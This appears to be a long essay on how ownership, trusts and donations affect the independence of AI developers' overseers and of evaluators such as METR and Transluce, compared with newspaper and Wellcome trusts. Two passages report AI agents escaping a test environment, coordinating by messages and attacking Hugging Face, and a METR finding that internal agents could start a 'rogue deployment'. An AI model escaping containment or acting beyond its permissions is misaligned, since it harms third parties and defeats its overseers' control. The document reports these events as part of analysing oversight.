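Special shares and independent directors can block unwanted owners and influence who leads a company. The Founders Share would still stop most buyers from taking over Reuters. At Anthropic, shareholders who wanted quicker profits could not remove the directors the trust had elected. Two of those directors, the pharmaceutical executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to the Reuters report. A safety researcher with bad news can at least hope to be heard by directors whom the founders cannot vote off the board.

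The researcher's own job has no such protection. Suppose a developer with a trust like Anthropic's has a safety team of 200, which reports that the next model is too dangerous to release, and managers respond by moving 100 of the team to other work. This doesn't change the board or involve a sale of the company, and it would probably not require advance notice to the trustees, who might learn of it from the press. They could then ask their directors to raise it with the chief executive. If that failed, all four directors would have to vote together to reverse the decision, or the trustees would have to replace those who refused. This could easily take months, by which time many of the 100 would have settled into new jobs or left the company.

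*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's filing expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. This limit is normal and reasonable. Trustees who meet a few times a year should not run a laboratory, and a company with two rival sets of managers would make worse decisions, including about safety. But the limit also lets managers control the budgets of the staff, and the contracts of the outside evaluators, who check the managers' work. Evans had the same problem at *The Times*, where the independent directors protected the editor's title but the owner controlled the budget.

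The trustees can speak in public, which costs nothing and might embarrass managers into changing course. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, ends with a commentary from the trust. But the company's own report is a poor place for a serious accusation, so it would help if the trust agreement let trustees publish separately whenever they chose.

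A charter could extend a special share's powers to cover safety spending. It might require the holder's consent before the company cut its safety budget by more than, say, a tenth in one year, or let the holder commission an outside evaluation at the company's expense, up to a fixed annual limit. Managers could get around the budget rule by relabelling ordinary product work as safety, so an outside accountant would have to check how the money was spent. The right to commission an evaluation is harder to evade, since the holder would pick the evaluator and see the invoice. That right would also have to include access to the models, because the company could otherwise pay for an evaluation but show the evaluator very little.

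Reuters has come closest to a guaranteed budget, through an ordinary contract. In 2018 Thomson Reuters sold most of its financial data business to investors led by the private-equity firm Blackstone. The new owners agreed to pay Reuters News at least $325 million a year, adjusted for inflation, to supply news for 30 years. In 2019 the payment was about half of the news division's revenue. The new owners cannot cut it over a story they dislike. A developer could sign a similar contract with an evaluator for ten years of testing at a fixed price, and give the holder of a special share the right to sue if the payments stopped.

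## Foundations whose income depends on the company they own

The special share held by Anthropic's trustees pays them nothing. Some non-profits, by contrast, own most of a company and depend on its profits. Newspaper owners liked this arrangement because one gift could keep a chain from buying the paper and also fund a good cause. But the non-profit's income falls when the company has a bad year.

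A company pays its owners last. It first pays its staff and suppliers, then interest on its debts, then tax. Its board keeps some of the remaining profit in the business and pays the rest to shareholders as a dividend, which becomes the foundation's budget. Suppose a newspaper takes in $200 million, spends $180 million and pays its foundation $10 million out of the profit. If revenue falls by 10% and costs stay the same, there is no profit left to pay a dividend from, and the foundation loses all its income.

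A company can't easily punish an owner that appoints its directors. But the owner may hesitate to do anything that would hurt the company, including publishing bad news about it.

### The Poynter Institute and the *Tampa Bay Times*

Nelson Poynter owned the *St. Petersburg Times* in Florida, which his father had bought in 1912. In the mid-1970s he founded a small school for journalists, the Modern Media Institute, which later took his name (WHYY, *A nonprofit lifeline for the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette*). When he died in 1978, he left the newspaper to the school. He wanted to ensure independent local ownership, according to Poynter (2026), the school's own news site. He deliberately chose a school because American tax law since 1969 has generally stopped a private foundation from holding more than about 20% of a business, while a school can own all of one.

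Poynter's gift did not include about 40% of the voting shares, which his relatives held. In 1988 they sold those shares to Robert Bass, a Texas investor who wanted the rest. The company bought Bass out in 1990 for about $56 million. After that the arrangement worked well for years. The *Times* ran as an ordinary taxpaying business, won Pulitzer Prizes, and paid dividends that covered much of the cost of teaching journalists from other papers.

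Karen Dunlap, then the institute's president, titled her 2011 chapter in Levy and Picard's collection "The Poynter Institute Preserves the St Petersburg Times". By then the money was already running short. Classified advertising had moved to the internet, and Florida's property crash had wiped out much of the housing advertising. US newspaper publishing revenue fell by 30% between 2007 and 2009, according to figures Levy quotes in the same book. The company sold its Washington publisher, Congressional Quarterly, in 2009. The dividends shrank and then stopped, so the institute had to look for grants and paying students.

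The paper was renamed the *Tampa Bay Times* in 2012. In 2016 it bought its rival, the *Tampa Tribune*, and closed it, which left the region with one large daily that carried a good deal of debt. In the summer of 2017 the company still owed $18 million to a Boston lender, Crystal Financial. To refinance, it borrowed $12 million from eight local lenders, known together as FBN Partners, and a Chicago firm agreed to lend up to $20 million more, with the institute's own assets as security (Poynter, 2017). Nelson Poynter had meant the newspaper to support the institute, but now the institute could lose its property if the newspaper failed to repay the Chicago firm.

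The local lenders included Jeff Vinik, who owned Tampa's ice hockey team and was a major property developer there. The *Times* covered both businesses and disclosed the loan in its stories about Vinik. There is no sign that it covered him more favorably, but a lender who can refuse to renew a loan has some influence over the borrower. An AI evaluator that borrowed from an investor in an AI developer would have the same problem, even if its trustees owned every share in the evaluator.

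The *Times* cut its print edition to two days a week in 2020, and in 2024 it set out to cut its payroll by a fifth. In the Tampa Bay Times' *Message from the CEO*, which introduces its journalism from 2025, the chief executive thanks subscribers, donors and community partners and tells them the paper could not publish a word without them. Fundraising letters often make such claims, but the paper does now ask the public for donations, though it once paid for a school.

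The institute has survived by taking on work beyond teaching. Poynter's *2025-2026 Impact Report* (2026) covers its teaching alongside an ethics centre, the fact-checking site PolitiFact, an international network of fact-checkers and a media-literacy programme. Some of this work made the institute partly dependent on Meta, which paid PolitiFact and other organisations to check claims on Facebook until it ended the American programme in 2025. Having lost the newspaper's dividends, the institute earned part of its income from a company whose platform it was checking and which could stop paying at any time.

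Paul Tash, who had led both the paper and the institute, retired in 2026. Neil Brown, a former editor of the *Times*, became head of Poynter. Almost fifty years after the gift, the paper still has its local owner, as Nelson Poynter asked, while many American papers have ended up in the hands of hedge funds. But the arrangement relied on the newspaper always making money.

### *Ouest-France* and an owner with few bills

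*Ouest-France*, a regional paper based in Rennes, is the best-selling daily in France. In 1990 its leading shareholders, fearing a takeover, transferred control of the group to a non-profit association. The association's members cannot take dividends or sell the paper for their own gain, and they choose new members themselves, much as the Scott trustees do.

The French association has hardly any costs beyond those of owning *Ouest-France*, whereas the Poynter Institute had teachers and a building to pay for. When profits are low, the paper can keep all of them without forcing the association to lay off staff. But the association has no other wealth, so it could not have rescued the paper from a long run of losses.

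The association's role in the paper's survival is easy to overstate. According to the same figures, newspaper revenue fell by 30% in the United States between 2007 and 2009 but by only 4% in France, so almost any owner would have had an easier time in Rennes than in Florida.

The comparison suggests that AI oversight should put ownership and spending in separate bodies. A body that only holds shares and appoints directors needs little money from the company, but one that also employs researchers or promises grants needs the company to do well so that it can pay for them.

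### How the Wellcome Trust sold its company

Henry Wellcome, who built a British drug company, died in 1936 and left all its shares to trustees who were to spend the income on medical research. For fifty years, almost all of the Wellcome Trust's income came from the company's dividends. The trust then sold the company in three stages.

| Year | What the trust did | Share of the company left |
|---|---|---|
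| 1986 | Sold shares to the public when the company joined the stock market | About three-quarters |
| 1992 | Sold a second block for more than £2 billion | About 40% |
| 1995 | Accepted a takeover by its rival Glaxo, which valued the company at about £9 billion | None |

The trustees could not invest freely under their existing powers, which had not kept pace with the size of the fund, so in the late 1980s they asked the High Court to widen them. A new trust could avoid that delay if its deed allowed sales from the start.

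The Wellcome Trust grew rich because it kept most of its shares in the drug company Wellcome while the company grew between 1986 and 1995. Investors paid £1.20 a share in 1986, and Glaxo paid more than £10 nine years later, so the first sale was by far the worst bargain. But the trustees couldn't have known in 1986 how much the shares would rise. From 1995 they had a broad portfolio, worth about £37 billion by 2024, and their research budget no longer depended on whether one firm's next drug worked. The share price of Glaxo's successor, GSK, is roughly where it was in 2000.

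The Wellcome Trust's spending rose from tens of millions of pounds a year to hundreds of millions during the 1990s. It paid for the Sanger Centre near Cambridge, which sequenced about a third of the human genome and released the data free to everyone. A trust that still depended on a drug company's profits might have done the same, but people would have wondered about its motives.

The trust also lost its say over the company. Wellcome's managers opposed the sale to Glaxo, which later closed the company's big laboratory at Beckenham. The trustees could accept this because their purpose was medical research, and the company was only a way to pay for it. A foundation set up to oversee a company's safety would face a much harder choice, unless it could sell its claim on the profits and keep its votes.

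### The OpenAI Foundation's stake and powers

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory and later added a for-profit arm to raise money. In October 2025 that arm became a public benefit corporation (Fortune, 2025). The non-profit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received about 26% of it, plus rights to further shares.

A tax filing shows that the OpenAI Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million. It ended the year with $140.2 billion of equity in OpenAI and share rights worth $26.8 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Practically all of its wealth is therefore in one developer.

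The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it is based, could have sued to stop its restructuring. They agreed not to, on conditions set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

| Matter | What the conditions provide | Possible weakness |
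|---|---|---|
| Company directors | The Foundation alone appoints them, and it can remove them | This lasts only while it holds a special class of share, Class N, which its board may choose to give up |
| Safety decisions | Directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits | OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety decision |
| Releases | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt one, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it | The committee consists of part-time directors |
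| Staff and technology | The company must supply what the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement | Most of that board also sits on the company's board |
| Change of control or mission | The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents | Notice gives the state time to act but no automatic veto |

On paper, the fourth condition gives the Foundation unusual power. Most overseers have to ask for staff and model access, but the Foundation can in effect decide what it needs and require the company to provide it. The company also cannot end the supply agreement without the Foundation's written consent.

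The conditions also have an outside enforcer, which Anthropic's trust lacks. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who under OpenAI's mission are all of humanity. California can take disputes to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can terminate the memorandum alone. If the Foundation proposes a change of control, California may also hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense. But an attorney general is an elected politician with many other cases, and will probably step in only when something has gone badly and publicly wrong.

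### How the Foundation has used its control

When the restructuring went through, a critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence emerged in May 2026, when Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had caused other delays by asking for more data, and he reported no pushback. None of the outside evaluators described earlier can do anything like this. But Kolter did not explain what the committee was worried about, so it is hard to tell whether it ever stopped a release that managers badly wanted.

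The next test of the safety committee's oversight went worse. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and around 700 joined the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. In late June, staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and campaigners who opposed the restructuring, reviewed the record and could not establish whether the safety committee had known of earlier warning signs.

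The group also found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company, although it had hired several people to run its grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain is not neutral, and the Foundation may have help that it hasn't announced. But if the committee has no staff, it may hear of problems as late as the Scott trustees did in 1966.

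In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, to its board and its safety committee. He will also be a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and has since evaluated advanced models for the US government, so he can question technical claims without relying on managers to explain them. His appointment met the states' deadline for adding a second Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board. The campaigners' *OpenAI Report Card* notes that only two of the eleven directors now meet that condition. The other nine sit on both boards, so when the Foundation considers overruling the company, they may be reviewing their own decisions.

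### The Foundation's grants for AI safety

The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor (2026) promised at least $1 billion over the following year, as the first part of a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to what the Foundation calls AI resilience. The plans included support for independent testing of models. A few months later, Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the resilience programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was completing more than $130 million of resilience grants. The programme covers model safety, biological threats, cyberattacks and the effects of AI on young people, and Zaremba did not say how much would go to each.

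Progress on model safety seems to have been slow. In August 2026 the Foundation was still advertising for a founding grantmaker in this area (*Program Officer, AI Model Safety*). In October it announced $50 million for 163 community non-profits (*Supporting Communities*, 2026), so it can evidently award grants when it has a programme ready.

A billion dollars is 0.6% of $167 billion. American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which here would be more than $8 billion, but the Foundation has a different legal status and no such duty. Some of the gap is excusable, since shares in an unlisted company are hard to turn into cash and the company often has to approve a sale. That excuse will be weaker once OpenAI lists its shares, which Not For Private Gain reports it plans to do in 2027 or sooner.

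Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on OpenAI's board, so a yearly grant from the Foundation would fail the test of financial independence about as clearly as a fee from the company. A single irrevocable cash gift would avoid this problem, and the $750 million fund calculated earlier would take less than 0.5% of the Foundation's assets.

### Can the main beneficiary also be the overseer?

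Suppose the safety committee is considering delaying an important model by six months, and investors would value OpenAI's shares 10% lower as a result. The Foundation would lose about $16.7 billion on paper, or more than sixteen years of grants at $1 billion a year. Some of those grants might have funded research on Alzheimer's disease. A conscientious director with no selfish motive could weigh the patients who would miss out against a risk that might never materialise, and let the release go ahead.

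The states' conditions are meant to prevent that reasoning by requiring directors to ignore shareholders' profits in safety decisions. But the Foundation is itself a shareholder, and its profits go to charity, so a director may find it easy to think of them as part of the mission. The rule is also very hard to enforce, because nobody can observe what directors are considering.

The best defence of the arrangement is that control gives the Foundation influence that no outsider has. It can stop a release, replace the directors and demand staff, and Kolter is entitled to everything the company's board receives on safety. METR, by contrast, had to let Anthropic remove much of the evidence from its published assessment. Even a very well-funded outside evaluator couldn't delay a model's release. Someone who cared only about results might reasonably prefer an overseer with a conflict of interest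 and a veto to an independent one that can only publish its findings.

Ownership may also encourage caution. If a disaster would destroy most of OpenAI's value, its largest charitable shareholder has a strong financial reason to prevent it. This incentive is strongest for catastrophes that would clearly be OpenAI's fault. It is weaker for harms that fall on other people, and weakest for a small chance of something terrible, which an investor may accept in return for a large gain.

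The Foundation could sell most of its claim on OpenAI's profits, invest the proceeds elsewhere and still appoint the board, whereas the Wellcome trustees had to choose between money and control. The California memorandum ties the Foundation's power over directors to its Class N shares and sets no minimum for its financial stake. Investors might object to a controller that would lose no money from a bad decision, although Anthropic's investors have accepted a trust in exactly that position. A safety committee is also more believable when the funding for its own grants doesn't depend on what it decides.

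Selling shares would not remove the overlap between the boards, which is probably the larger problem. A director who sits on both would still have to judge his own decisions.

### The arithmetic of concentration

The Foundation is rich enough to keep operating after losing most of its money. It would still have about $67 billion if OpenAI's shares fell by 60%. An evaluator whose endowment was held in a developer's shares would be far more vulnerable to such a fall, because it would be spending close to the most its fund could support.

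Let w be the proportion of a fund in one company and d the fall in that company's shares. If the other investments hold their value, the fund falls by

w × d

If a fund holds 80% of its assets in one developer and that developer's shares fall by 60%, the fund loses 48% of its value (0.8 × 0.6). The budget of an evaluator that spends a fixed 4% of a $1 billion fund would fall from $40 million to $20.8 million. The fund would then have to grow by 92% to recover its original value. The smoothing rules described earlier would spread the cuts over a few years but could not prevent them.

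| Share of the fund in one developer | Fall in the fund if the shares fall 60% | Yearly budget afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | $37.6m |
| 30% | 18% | $32.8m |
| 50% | 30% | $28.0m |
| 80% | 48% | $20.8m |
| 100% | 60% | $16.0m |

These figures make the concentrated fund look slightly better than it is, because a slump in AI shares would probably pull down its other investments too. Evaluators that rely on donors with AI shares are indirectly exposed to a similar risk. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) links the field's next wave of funding to stock-market listings.

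The same formula can be used to estimate how much an evaluator would lose by publishing an honest but damaging report. Suppose the report lowers the developer's share price by 5%. If the evaluator holds 80% of its fund in those shares, the fund loses 4%, or $40 million, which is the evaluator's entire annual budget. If it holds 10%, the fund loses $5 million. The evaluator's managers could calculate the loss before publishing, which could give them a reason to soften the report's summary.

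### Selling on a schedule

A donor whose wealth comes from a developer will often want to give shares in it. The evaluator can accept them safely enough if the deed requires it to sell them by fixed dates. For example, the deed for the same $1 billion fund, with $800 million in one developer and $200 million in other investments, could require the trustees to sell a quarter of the original shares at the end of each year for four years. The table compares this with keeping all the shares. It leaves out returns on the other investments and spending by the evaluator during those years, so that the effect of the sales is easy to see.

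| What the developer's shares do | Fund after four years, no sales | Fund after four years, scheduled sales |
|---|---|---|
| Fall 60% in the first year and stay there | $520m | $520m |
| Stay flat for two years, fall 60% in the third and stay there | $520m | $760m |
| Rise 25% a year for two years, fall 60% in the third and stay there | $700m | $1,013m |
| Rise 25% a year for four years | $2,153m | $1,641m |
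| Double every year | $13,000m | $6,200m |

The schedule does not protect the fund from a crash before the first sale. If the trustees sold the first quarter of the shares on the day the gift arrived, the fund in the top row would end at $640 million instead of $520 million. In the second row, the schedule halves the loss from 48% to 24% because the trustees have already sold half the shares when the price falls.

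In the last two rows, the scheduled fund ends up smaller than the one that kept its shares. If the shares rise by 25% a year, it ends up 24% smaller, or about 17% smaller if the other investments earn 7% a year. If the shares double every year, it ends up less than half the size. Some AI developers have grown about that fast, and an evaluator's trustees would find the shortfall painful. But an evaluator that needs $40 million a year gains much less from a thirteenth billion dollars than it would lose if its budget were halved, and in both rows the scheduled fund ends well above where it began.

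The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth $167 billion at the end of 2025, and Not For Private Gain put it at close to $200 billion nine months later. If the Foundation had been able to sell a quarter of its stake at the start of 2026, it would have missed roughly $8 billion of growth, less whatever it earned on the proceeds. But it would also have had about $42 billion that didn't depend on how OpenAI performed.

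The schedule has to be binding because trustees will nearly always have a reason to wait. Selling looks foolish while the shares are rising, and after a fall trustees want to hold out for a recovery. A clause that let them skip a sale if the price was "unreasonably low" would allow them to delay in the years when the schedule mattered.

Discretion over when to sell shares is also risky for an overseer with inside knowledge. An embedded evaluator, or a safety committee that reads confidential incident reports, may know that a model has problems before investors do. If it then sold shares in a listed developer, it could be breaking insider trading law. If it delayed a sale until the effects of a bad report had passed, people would fairly ask why. American rules allow a holder to set a selling plan in advance, while it has no inside information, and have a broker carry it out. Investors then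 can't infer from the sales what the overseer has found.

Very large holdings need to be sold more slowly. Selling a $640 million stake in a listed company worth a trillion dollars would barely affect the share price, but selling $40 billion a year could push it down. Existing shareholders also usually can't sell for about six months after a company lists. The Wellcome trustees took nine years to sell their holding. An evaluator with a smaller stake has less reason to wait and could reasonably finish in one or two years.

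## Donations, including gifts from people with AI wealth

Few evaluators will ever own a large block of shares. Most non-profit evaluators depend on donations, and many of the people who worry about AI and can afford large gifts got rich from AI companies. METR responds by turning down gifts from developers' employees, while Transluce, another American non-profit that tests advanced models, accepts them and publishes how much of its income they supply.

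### METR's ban and Transluce's disclosure

METR reports that it has never accepted funding from an AI company. It also refuses donations that employees of the leading developers make or direct. Wealthy Americans often give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. The charity legally makes the gift, so employees could easily get round a rule that covered only donations they made themselves and not those they directed.

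METR used to be less strict about donations. In the fundraising post that mentioned developers' rising pay, METR said it was open to gifts from developers' employees, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

METR got its first large grant through the Audacious Project, a funding scheme housed at the conference organisation TED. The scheme raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project between METR and the research organisation RAND, and about $17 million of that was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR's other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Sijbrandij Foundation, pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The UK's AI Security Institute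 has also given money, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, allows it to take money from AI developers and their employees, and to charge developers for evaluations. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations.

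| | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Money from developers | Has accepted none | Allowed, though it received none in 2025 |
| Gifts from developers' employees | Refuses them | Accepts them and publishes their share of revenue |
| Free model use or computing | Accepts it and acknowledges it on its website | Accepts it and discloses it in the research that uses it |
| Conditions on gifts | Gifts through its recommended donation platform arrive unrestricted | No funder may control its output or forbid a line of inquiry |

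Transluce also holds no shares in AI developers and does not let staff with a significant financial interest in a developer evaluate that developer's systems. Its policy counts the OpenAI Foundation as a developer, so Transluce could not present a grant from the Foundation as independent philanthropy.

### What a ban costs and what disclosure leaves out

If Transluce had followed METR's rule in 2025, it would have lost 38% of its revenue. A cap would have been cheaper. Suppose Transluce had limited gifts from any one developer's employees to 15% of its revenue. It could then have kept $12 of every $32 that came from Anthropic's employees, and its total revenue would have fallen by a fifth. (For every $100 of actual revenue, $68 came from other sources. Adding $12 makes $80, of which $12 is 15%.)

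A ban loses an evaluator money but gives it a simple answer to suspicious readers. Disclosure leaves readers to decide how far to discount a report, and people may not be good at this. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked participants to guess the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. They suggested about $20 when participants did not know about this incentive and about $24 when they did, and participants did not discount the advice enough. The experiment is a good reason not to assume that publishing a percentage solves the problem, although guessing the value of coins is very different from judging a safety report, and Transluce's donors pay no bonus for favorable findings.

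The two evaluators also disclose different details about their donors. METR names many of its donors but doesn't say how much each gave, so a reader can't tell whether the largest supplies 5% of its income or 50%. Some of this is deliberate, since METR (2026) assigns information about its funding to one of six confidentiality levels. Transluce's policy gives percentages but no names. If 32% of its revenue came from forty Anthropic employees, no single one could do it much harm by ending their donations, but if most of that 32% came from two, either of them could.

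METR's and Transluce's rules both depend on where a donor works. A junior engineer at a developer who holds $50,000 of its shares can't give METR $100, but METR's ban, as worded, would let an outside investor with $1 billion of the same shares give millions. Transluce's published figure counts only gifts from people who worked for a developer when they gave, so it would leave out the investor's gift and one from an engineer who had resigned the month before and kept all their shares.

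### Donors who hold AI shares

Anthropic announced in May 2021 that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had led its first funding round and that Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt were among the other investors. All three also fund work on AI safety. The table lists their ties and those of other donors.

| Donor | Tie to a developer | Evaluator supported |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through Coefficient Giving | Invested in Anthropic in 2021; their fortune came from Facebook | Epoch AI |
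| Jaan Tallinn, the main source of money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Led Anthropic's 2021 round | METR |
| Eric Schmidt, through Schmidt Sciences | Invested in Anthropic in 2021; earlier ran Google | METR |
| Individuals from Jane Street | Their firm invested in Anthropic in 2026 | METR |
| Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI | Usually receive part of their pay in shares | Transluce |

These ties vary a lot in strength. GIC (2026), Singapore's state investment fund, lists Jane Street among the significant investors in the round that Anthropic closed in May 2026. But Jane Street is a trading firm with many other sources of profit, so a bad year at Anthropic would hardly affect its staff. Tallinn and Schmidt may have sold some or all of what they bought in 2021, and neither seems to have published how much, if any, he still holds.

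In 2025, Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, and Tuna, a former journalist, moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a non-profit vehicle, according to Longterm Wiki, which compiles its entries from other sources. The couple have given away more than $4 billion, including more than $600 million in 2025, according to *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025).

Bass (2026), a critic of METR who posts on the social network X, claims that the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, now holds this stock, and that the stock is worth more than $7.7 billion and makes up most of the foundation's portfolio. Public tax data can't confirm or refute this, because the latest year in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* ended in June 2024, before the transfer, and the entry doesn't list shareholdings. The foundation had $7.9 billion in assets at the end of that year.

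The claimed value is plausible. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that they valued it at $965 billion after its latest funding round. A stake worth $500 million at the first valuation would be worth about $7.8 billion at the second, or somewhat less because Anthropic issued new shares in between. If Good Ventures holds such a stake and its other assets are worth what they were in 2024, Anthropic shares make up about half of its portfolio.

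Once a charity owns the shares, Moskovitz and Tuna can't get richer from them, which removes an important personal motive. But they are two of Good Ventures' three directors. If Good Ventures holds the shares, they still have a large say in where the proceeds go, and they have far more to give away when Anthropic does well.

A donor's tie to a developer can also long predate the current AI boom. Moskovitz's fortune began at Facebook, now Meta, and Schmidt's began at Google. An evaluator that refused money from anyone who got rich from a developer would have to turn away some of the largest donors in American technology.

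### The Anthropic founders' pledge

Future gifts could be much larger than any of these. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Nearly all of that wealth is Anthropic equity. If each founder held 1% of a company worth $1.5 trillion (the 1% is only for illustration), the pledges would come to $84 billion.

The founders have only promised to give, and they can decide when to do so and who benefits. Fortune notes critics' complaint that most signers of the Giving Pledge, an older promise by billionaires to give away most of their money, have yet to follow through. Even if the founders eventually gave away every dollar, any evaluator hoping for some of it would have a reason to stay on good terms with the people who run Anthropic while most of the money remained undistributed. The founders could also give away their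 equity without losing voting control.

METR's ban covers the founders, since they are employees. A founder who wanted to support METR would have to donate to an independent foundation and give up any say over its grants. Transluce could accept a founder's gift directly and include it in its published percentage, which might become very large. Anthropic has also offered to match some of its employees' share donations. An evaluator should report any matching money separately, because it comes from the developer itself.

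### The critics

In November 2026, Bak-Coleman compared evaluators' donors to the oil industry. Bak-Coleman expected defenders to reply that some billionaires had already moved their stakes into charities, or that former employees had sold their shares, but thought neither would fix the structure. In December, Bak-Coleman added in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, lets donors' stakes in AI companies go undisclosed.

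In September, Gyges (2026) criticized METR more bluntly in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, which is subtitled "No." Two of its arguments are about money. The first is that METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free tokens, which are developers' main product. Gyges doesn't suggest that METR would resell the tokens, but thinks accepting a product worth millions of dollars is incompatible with independence.

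This seems partly right. Evaluators can't test a model without using it, and free use for that purpose is more like letting an inspector into the building than paying the inspector. But METR's free tokens also cover its other research, and Anthropic itself wants evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of the company they evaluate. METR could answer most of the criticism by publishing what a year's free tokens would have cost at list prices, and by paying for any it uses for purposes other than evaluations.

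Gyges's second argument concerns the source of a grant. METR received $10 million from a RAND programme, and the programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR, but admits to having no proof. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, also funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly ended that connection.

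The RAND grant matters for METR's independence only if Coefficient could react to METR's findings. If RAND chose METR independently and had already received the money, Coefficient could do little about a report it disliked. But if RAND's programme needs a new grant from Coefficient every year or two, its managers might consider what Coefficient wants before renewing METR's. Publishing the grant's length and who made the final decision would show which case is closer to the truth. Bass's claim that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" goes well beyond this evidence.

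### Three replies and how far they go

Transluce has said in writing that donors don't control its findings, and METR receives unrestricted gifts, which leave it free to choose its own work. But donors still decide whether to give again the next year. Coefficient Giving requires staff who investigate possible grants to disclose their conflicts of interest, and may then bring in an independent reviewer or take the person off the grant. Those rules don't apply to the couple who provide the money.

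The size of the stake shows how the donor's and evaluator's incentives differ. Suppose a report lowered Anthropic's value by 1%. A fund with $7.7 billion of its shares would lose $77 million, more than three times Epoch AI's $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving. If the fund then cut all its grants by 1%, an evaluator with a grant of that size would lose only $227,000, hardly enough to change its conclusions. The evaluator would lose far more if the donor blamed the report for the loss and withdrew the whole grant. There is no sign that Moskovitz or Tuna has ever done this.

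METR's defence in *Why donate?* is that it relies on "a wide range of independent donors". This protects well against the anger of any one donor, since an evaluator with ten equal donors loses only 10% of its income when one leaves. But the donors may be less independent of each other than they look. If six of the ten hold most of their wealth in AI shares, and a 60% fall in those shares leads them to cut their gifts by 60%, the evaluator loses 36% of its income at once. Donors who share friends and beliefs might also all take offence at the same report.

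METR has also reported findings that developers can't have welcomed. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its Frontier Risk Report, which examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running by themselves without people knowing.

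That is a serious thing to publish about four companies that had voluntarily given METR access, but it's weaker evidence of independence from donors. Many of METR's donors give because they believe AI is dangerous, so a frightening report may be what they hoped to support. A donor who owns AI shares and also fears AI has a financial reason to want reassuring findings and a personal reason to want alarming ones, and nobody can predict which would matter more. Bass believes that the money encourages alarm, because Anthropic's growth enriches the groups that warn about AI.

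METR's October 2026 report on Anthropic illustrates the difficulty. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. This finding might alarm a regulator but delight an investor considering Anthropic's share sale. Anthropic wrote to a British parliamentary committee that it broadly agreed with the conclusions (White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). It refused to give the committee the passages it had removed, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

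A result that disappoints both AI developers and worried donors is better evidence of independence, and METR has published at least one. In 2025 it ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when using them. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but at the time the result was bad news for companies selling them and awkward for anyone who thought AI was about to speed up its own development.

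### What foundation money did to journalism

Researchers were studying donors' influence on newsrooms before anyone funded AI evaluators. *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (Scott, Bunce and Wright, 2019) draws on 74 interviews with journalists at non-profit outlets covering international news and with the foundations most active in funding them. The foundations generally did not try to influence the content of particular stories. But their money encouraged longer articles that covered a few themes outside the day's main news and could show some "impact" on the world. Journalists also took on more work unrelated to reporting or editing.

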